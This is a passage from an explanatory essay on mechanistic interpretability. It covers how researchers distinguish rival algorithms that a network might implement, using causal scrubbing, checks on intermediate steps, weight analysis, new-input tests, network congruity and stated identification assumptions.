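### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each serves its purpose. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, so a physicist can use either to calculate an orbit. Similarly, an engineer who wants to predict how a network will respond to certain edits can use any algorithm that predicts those responses accurately. On this view, researchers should state what an explanation is for and test whether it serves that purpose.

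This is a good reply when the rivals make the same predictions about everything the user will do. The three models of stress, sleep and mood predict mood from stress equally well in similar people, but a clinic that plans to treat poor sleep needs to know which one is right. Likewise, two algorithms can agree on all the tested swaps but differ on the inputs that matter most to a safety team.

A researcher who relies on the pragmatic reply should claim only that the algorithm predicts the network's responses to these swaps. Several algorithms can do that, but saying that the network implements one of them usually means that it doesn't work in some incompatible way.

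### What causal scrubbing could not distinguish

Interpretability researchers encountered a version of this problem with causal scrubbing, a test that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022. The researcher replaces the network's internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For instance, if a part of the network only checks whether a number is above 3, its value for 5 should be interchangeable with its value for 8. The hypothesis passes if the network's average error stays the same.

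Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried this on small programs whose workings they knew, and the test often worked. When a program added four digits in a fixed order, hypotheses with the wrong order produced larger errors, unless they only swapped the first two digits, which leaves the intermediate sums unchanged.

But the test can't show how a network carries out a single step. If the hypothesis is that one part of a network sorts a list, the test can't show whether that part uses quicksort or mergesort, two sorting methods with the same results. A commenter pointed out that a hypothesis with the stages of quicksort as separate steps would fail on a network that used mergesort. Intervention accuracy has the same limitation. A score for "the network adds the first two numbers" is no evidence about how it adds them, but a hypothesis with the stages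 of the addition as separate steps could test that.

Their other finding is that a false hypothesis can pass when the test compares only average error. In their example, a program is supposed to compute XOR but always returns the first bit of its input, so its average error is 0.5. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, which allows the first bit to be replaced at random. Doing so corrects some of the program's outputs and makes others wrong, but the average error remains 0.5, so the false hypothesis passes perfectly.

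Intervention accuracy avoids this mistake because it compares the network with the algorithm on each swap, instead of comparing two averages. The first bit equals the second on only half the inputs, so even without swaps the false hypothesis would match the network only half the time.

### Checking the steps as well as the answers

One way to separate rivals with similar scores is to compare their intermediate values with the network's. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four requirements, which they call axioms. Two functions connect the network and the algorithm: one translates activations into the algorithm's values, and the other translates those values back into activations. A researcher can then check how often each of these conditions fails:

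1. After each step, the network's translated state equals the value that the algorithm has computed from the original input.
2. The same is true for each step taken separately, starting from the network's own translated state.
3. Replacing all of the network's steps up to some point with the algorithm's result leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing a single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

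The third and fourth conditions concern only final answers, as intervention accuracy does. The other two compare the steps directly.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 possible assignments of true and false to the variables. The network was right 99.76% of the time. Its first block seemed to read the clauses, and 34 neurons in its second block seemed to test assignments.

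They compared two accounts of these neurons. In the simple account, each neuron becomes active if any assignment on its own list makes the formula true. In the more complex account, a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the assignments) determines whether the neuron is active. These are the upper 95% limits for the error rates:

| Check | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
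| Predicted states of the 34 neurons are wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer changes after replacement | 0.3% | 1.3% |

A researcher who looked only at final answers would prefer the simple lists, but the decision trees describe the neurons better. Both error rates for the neurons look high partly because getting any one of the 34 neurons wrong counts as a failure. If the neurons' errors were independent, an error rate of 18.2% would correspond to about 0.6% per neuron, and 30.9% to about 1.1%.

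Comparing intermediate values also requires deciding what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues also examined a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. When they treated two internal values as equal if both had the same effect on later steps, the error for one component was at most 0.03%. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the error was 100%. The first rule ignores differences that don't affect the output, but it makes the check less independent of the output. Researchers should choose the rule before comparing rival algorithms.

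### Evidence from weights and new inputs

The weights can also rule out rival algorithms. In the logic network, all 34 neurons push the answer towards "can be true", and any one of them can produce that answer when highly active. The last step therefore works like a logical OR rather than a majority vote. This evidence depends less on the choice of test inputs because the weights are the same for every input. The weights also show that the direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network is misleading, because one of the units it uses has no effect on the output. Such arguments are much harder to make in a large language model, where a variable may pass through many layers and share its neurons with other variables.

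New inputs may provide a simpler test, because the researcher can compare each algorithm's prediction with the network's ordinary answer without swapping anything. For example, the two-price and midpoint algorithms from the Alpaca study give the same answers as long as the lower price comes first, but they differ on whether 6 dollars is between 8 and 5 dollars, in that order. The two-price algorithm checks whether the amount is above the first price and below the second, so it answers no. The midpoint algorithm answers yes, because 6 is 0.5 away from the midpoint of 6.5, which is less than half the width of the range, 1.5.

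Such a result needs careful interpretation, because a network that checks both prices might first put them in order and also answer yes. Unusual wording could also make the network behave in a way that neither algorithm describes. The test is most convincing when the researcher registers the predictions beforehand and several kinds of new input favour the same algorithm. It is worth running because an interpretation is, as Scheurer and colleagues put it, "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Programs that behave alike on test data may behave very differently elsewhere.

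### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work the same way, without requiring a description of how either works. They consider alignment with a proposed algorithm necessary but not sufficient to show that a network implements it.

The method compares two networks by first making variants of each, changing only parts that don't seem to matter for the task. A variant should therefore use the same algorithm as the original. The method then checks whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. States count as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant and 1 if there is no consistent difference.

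Sun and Toneva tested the method by building 100 networks for each of six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The measure therefore distinguished the algorithms and reflected how closely related they were.

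Sun and Toneva then compared language models that complete sentences with the right name. Earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers could only suggest a possible reason.

To help choose between A and B, a researcher could build some networks that implement A and others that implement B, and check which group the trained network resembles. If it resembles neither group, that would suggest a third algorithm. The comparison depends on correctly identifying the parts that don't matter, and findings from built networks may not generalise to trained ones.

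### Stating what the claim assumes

Researchers can rarely rule out every rival algorithm, so they should say which ones they are assuming away. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers must state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support one causal explanation over others. Economists routinely state such assumptions when they make causal claims. Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification", and they note that high intervention accuracy can come from a spurious alignment that the search has learned.

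Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed the assumptions in part. They report the same result for 30 papers, but they judged those from titles, abstracts and other basic details, which would seldom reveal whether a paper contains such a section. The smaller sample is better evidence that such sections are uncommon, although they chose its papers deliberately rather than at random. Of the 30 papers, they count between 19 and 26 that treat a good score as a substitute for stating assumptions, depending on how they resolve disagreements between the two people who classified the papers.

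Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the evidence that would count against it. They should also discuss how their conclusions would change. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from a completed checklist.

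For the price task, a researcher might assume that the part of the network aligned with the lower-price check holds the result of the comparison, not the amount and the price separately. The researcher could test this by splitting that part, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT. If one piece carried the amount, the researcher could claim only that the network has the information it needs to make the comparison.
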